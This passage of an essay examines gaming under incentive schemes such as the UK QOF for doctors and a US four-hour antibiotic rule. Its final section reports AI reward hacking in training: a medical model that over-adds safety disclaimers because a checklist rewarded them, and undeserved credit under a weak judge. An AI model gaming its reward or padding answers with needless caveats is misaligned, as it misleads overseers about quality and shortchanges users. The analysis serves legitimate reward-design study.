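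Each patient counted as a yes or a no, but pay rose with the share of patients who passed. Under the original rules, controlling high blood pressure was worth up to 56 points. A patient passed if the latest reading was 150/90 or lower, and payment rose steadily as the share who passed went from 25 to 70 percent. A practice that reached 52 percent was 60 percent of the way through that range, so it earned 60 percent of the points, worth £4,200 at the second year's price. Each additional patient who passed added the same amount until the practice reached 70 percent, after which pay stopped rising.

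Doctors could also use *exception reporting* to leave patients out of the calculation if they ignored three invitations, refused treatment, were too frail to benefit or were already on the highest suitable dose. Without this option, doctors would have had a reason to give futile treatment or to drop uncooperative patients from the practice. But it also offered an easy way to raise the score. Suppose the practice above has 100 patients with high blood pressure and leaves out 10 of the 48 who miss the target. Its success rate rises from 52 to 58 percent and its pay for the item rises by about a fifth, without any change in the patients' health.

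Most practices used their power to exclude patients sparingly. *What did we learn from 12 years of QOF?* (Guthrie and Tang, 2016) reports that the typical practice left out 5.3 percent of patients, which raised its income by 2.8 percent. The excluded patients were older and had more illnesses than average, as one would expect if doctors were using the rule properly. But a few practices had suspiciously high rates, and doctors were somewhat more likely to exclude patients who lived in poor areas or belonged to ethnic minorities.

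#### Paid and unpaid care

Care was already improving before 2004, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the scheme's effect. Ho and colleagues instead reviewed studies that let them compare recorded care with its earlier trend. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

| Items | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid | 0.0 | −1.9 |
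| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Payment made improvement come sooner, but after three years the typical item was hardly better than its old trend would have predicted. This may understate the benefit, because some items were close to 100 percent and could not have kept improving at the old pace. The gains were largest where care had been poor and for tasks that need a separate appointment, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes. Performance on these tasks was 24.3 points above trend after one year and 10.1 points above after three. Results such as controlled blood pressure were only 2.6 points above trend after one year and slightly below it after three.

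The sharp falls in scores after payment was withdrawn could mean that payment had been sustaining good care, or that doctors stopped recording what they did. Ho and colleagues suspect that changes in recording explain part of both the gains and the falls. If nobody records a patient's blood pressure, the patient counts as a failure, even if healthy.

*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) studied 36 practices in east London that could switch to a local scheme for more rounded care without losing money. The 29 that switched saw only a small drop in their QOF results. But they chose to switch and moved to another set of incentives, so the study doesn't show what happens when payment stops and nothing replaces it.

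Evidence on patients' health is mixed. By the third year, emergency admissions for conditions the scheme covered had fallen by roughly 8 percent relative to other admissions, although other health policies changed in the same period. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries.

The figures for unpaid care come from *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, in which Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues followed 23 paid and 19 unpaid activities. Unpaid care kept improving, but more slowly than before. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of neglect when paid and unpaid work compete for the same hours. But *Multitasking two part contracts and bunching an application to doctors tasks* (2025) finds that in UK family doctors' care of chronic diseases, some tasks make others easier and none makes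 another harder. For example, checking blood pressure takes only a few more minutes once a patient has come in for a blood test. The method relies on points where the payment rate changes, so it probably reveals more about paid tasks than about care outside the scheme.

Care got worse in some ways that no checklist measured. The share of patients who could see their usual doctor fell by 6.7 percentage points between 2003 and 2007. Guthrie and Tang suggest that contributing factors may include a government push for faster appointments and the new single-disease clinics that practices set up to meet their targets.

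#### Blood pressure just under the target

Blood pressure readings are useful for detecting gaming because chance should put about as many just above a target as just below it. Some early studies found slightly too many readings just below the target and slightly too few just above, while others found no such pattern. Later, stronger evidence shows that readings that counted toward payment were lower, and more often exactly at the target, than readings taken at other times of the year.

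For a while, the scheme set a stricter target for younger patients with high blood pressure. Records of 107,148 people show that the target raised the share of patients on blood pressure drugs by 1.2 percentage points, as the designers intended. Among patients whose first reading missed the stricter target, the share measured again rose by 8.8 points. Doctors exempted slightly more patients (0.8 points). The share of patients recorded as exactly meeting the target rose by 3.1 points, to 16.6 percent.

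Repeating a high blood pressure reading is often good medical practice, because one high result can be a fluke. But repeating only the readings that fail also raises the clinic's score. If a patient has an even chance of meeting the target at each reading, a second reading raises the chance of a recorded pass from 50 to 75 percent with no change in the patient's health.

Some patients got treatment they would otherwise have missed, but some records became less accurate. Defenders of such schemes have this trade-off in mind. For high blood pressure, the treatment is probably worth more than the lost accuracy, unless a falsely low reading leads a doctor to leave a sick patient untreated.

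#### Items that doctors didn't believe in

Doctors gamed the checklist more when they doubted an item's value. From 2006, practices earned points for using a questionnaire to assess how severe a patient's depression was at diagnosis. Many doctors thought this pointless. Instead of depression, some began recording "low mood" or similar symptoms, which didn't trigger the requirement. The shift was small, but Guthrie and Tang consider it the most convincing evidence of gaming they found. They contrast the questionnaire with the original clinical items, which followed a decade of guidelines and training and already had most doctors' support.

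The scheme also wasted money where no one gamed it. To encourage action on obesity, it paid practices to keep a register of obese patients, but a practice earned the full payment as soon as it listed one patient. Its weights were poorly chosen too. In *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012) found no relationship between the payment for each item and the lives and healthy years it could be expected to save. Payments seem to have reflected workload instead, but only roughly. Controlling a patient's blood pressure could earn more than twice as much for one illness as for another.

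### Antibiotics within four hours

Pneumonia can kill quickly, so prompt treatment seems worth rewarding. The case for a four-hour limit on starting antibiotics rested largely on records of older American patients. Houck and colleagues reported in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2004 that 11.6 percent of patients who got antibiotics within four hours of reaching hospital died within 30 days, compared with 12.7 percent of those who waited longer. The study could not show that the delay caused the extra deaths, because patients with unclear symptoms often wait longer for treatment and may be more likely to die for other reasons.

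Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, adopted the four-hour standard and published each hospital's success rate. Most hospitals lost money only if they refused to report their results.

The measure counted only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, so giving antibiotics to someone who turned out to have heart failure didn't lower the hospital's score. Suppose 100 patients arrive short of breath and 60 have pneumonia. Doctors who wait for X-rays treat 45 of the 60 within four hours and score 75 percent. If they give everyone antibiotics at the door, they score 100 percent, and 40 people get a drug they don't need.

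Two hospital studies suggest that doctors diagnosed pneumonia less accurately when they were expected to give antibiotics within four hours. Kanwar and colleagues (*Chest*, 2007) compared patients whom one hospital admitted with suspected pneumonia in 2003 and in 2005, before and after the limit dropped from eight hours to four. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 54 to 66 percent, but the share who had pneumonia fell from 76 to 59 percent, and patients got more antibiotics on average. Welker and colleagues (*Archives of Internal Medicine*, 2008) also found less accurate diagnoses under the four-hour rule, with no real reduction in the time patients waited for their first dose.

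The harm may not have been widespread. In a national sample of emergency visits by people with breathing problems, Friedberg and colleagues (*American Journal of Managed Care*, 2009) found no increase in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use after hospitals' results became public. A national sample could miss changes at hospitals that were trying hard to improve their scores, but the finding makes a general rise in needless treatment unlikely.

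The four-hour limit also had the usual faults of a yes/no item. A patient treated after ten minutes counted the same as one treated after three hours and fifty-nine minutes. Once four hours had passed, the score gave staff no further reason to hurry.

In 2007, Medicare extended the time limit for giving antibiotics to six hours and let hospitals leave out patients whose diagnosis had been uncertain. It dropped the measure in 2012, but in 2015 it began timing antibiotics again as part of SEP-1, its sepsis measure.

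### What separates the better bargains from the worse ones

| Scheme | Reward or penalty | What an item recorded | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by results | Two thirds of the grant for a day pupil over six, often shared with the teacher | A basic skill, tested on one day | Very little for individual pupils |
| Share of pupils proficient | Sanctions, up to replacing staff | A test score, above or below a mark | Little |
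| QOF | 20 to 25 percent of a practice's income | Mostly steps of care, with some results | Wide, through exception reporting |
| Antibiotic timing | Mainly reputation | One step of care, before or after a deadline | None at first, then an exclusion for uncertain cases |

The size of the reward doesn't explain the differences. Family doctors had a large share of their income at stake, and most of their gaming was modest. Hospitals had little money at stake on antibiotic timing, but some still seem to have treated people who weren't ill, so concern for reputation can evidently be enough to cause gaming. Money probably did make things worse in Victorian schools, where a bad examination day could cost a teacher part of a year's pay.

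The record only partly supports the idea that items work better the closer they are to the outcome that matters. Victorian schools were supposed to teach reading, but once the inspector had to use a book the pupils already knew, the test measured memory. Blood pressure is closer to good health than a completed screening form is, but it depends on much that a doctor can't control, and QOF changed it much less than it changed screening. The reading is also easy to distort when the person being paid takes it, just as teachers marking their own pupils in England's phonics check gave extra marks at the borderline. The time of an antibiotic dose is harder to falsify, but it was only weakly linked to survival.

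Allowing room for judgment helped more than it hurt. Exception reporting made it easy for dishonest practices to cheat, but few seem to have done so much. It also kept doctors from having to choose between their pay and a frail patient's comfort. The antibiotic rule had no similar exception until 2007, so a doctor who sensibly waited for an X-ray could lower the hospital's score. England's writing framework later allowed more judgment too, by letting teachers discount a single weakness in a pupil's writing.

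Four schemes from different countries and centuries can't show which of these features matters most. Still, the gains were clearest where people had been neglecting something plainly worth doing, such as eye screening for diabetic patients. The antibiotic rule was the worst of the four. It rewarded a step that is right only for some patients, set a deadline that sometimes came before doctors could tell which ones, and carried no penalty for giving antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. There is little evidence that it saved lives, so it had no clear benefit to offset even limited harm.

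### How far this applies to trained models

Several of these failures have close parallels in training. Giving antibiotics to every breathless patient resembles what happened with the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained, which added safety disclaimers to far more of its answers because the checklist rewarded them and hardly penalized excess. The Chicago schools chose to concentrate on pupils near the mark. GRPO with a single yes/no reward has a similar effect, since the policy learns most from prompts it gets right about half the time, but this results from the arithmetic rather than from anyone's decision.

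People, however, care about more than their score. The Bristol teacher cut back the unpaid subjects reluctantly, and only when the grant forced the cuts. Most doctors didn't exclude awkward patients, though doing so would have raised their pay. A policy in training may keep good habits from its earlier training, but the reward does nothing to preserve them, and each update strengthens whatever scored well. A designer therefore can't copy exception reporting by letting a model decide which items apply to its own answer. Unless the judge checks each exemption, training would probably teach the model to mark hard items as not applicable.

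A model in training also gets far more chances to find a checklist's weaknesses than a school did. A Victorian school faced its inspector about once a year, which gave it at most about 35 chances over the life of the system to learn what he would accept. Gunjal and colleagues used roughly 20,000 medical questions, and one pass through them with 16 answers to each gives a model about 320,000 scored attempts. When the blood pressure target became stricter, the share of patients recorded exactly at the target rose by about 3 percentage points. By the end of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training with a weak judge, about two thirds of newly earned credit was undeserved. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a loophole people use only occasionally could come to dominate a model's answers, so a low rate of gaming among doctors does not show that the same checklist is safe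 for training.

Doctors' recorded care fell within a year of the payments ending. But when the reward stops, a model keeps what it has learned, including tricks, until someone trains it again. A developer can therefore use a checklist briefly and keep the benefit, which the health service could not do, but can't expect the tricks to fade.

The developer's main advantage is being able to repeat the experiment. The health service introduced QOF across the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group of practices, and researchers still disagree about how much it achieved. Nor can anyone rerun the school scheme of 1862 under a different rule. A developer can train the same model twice with different rewards, test both versions on unseen questions, have doctors read the answers, and go back to the earlier version if the new one is worse. For a government, a scheme with some gaming may be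 better than leaving a serious problem alone while it looks for a perfect measure. A developer has less reason to accept gaming without testing for it, because checking whether the answers improved is a small burden compared with releasing a model whose answers got worse.
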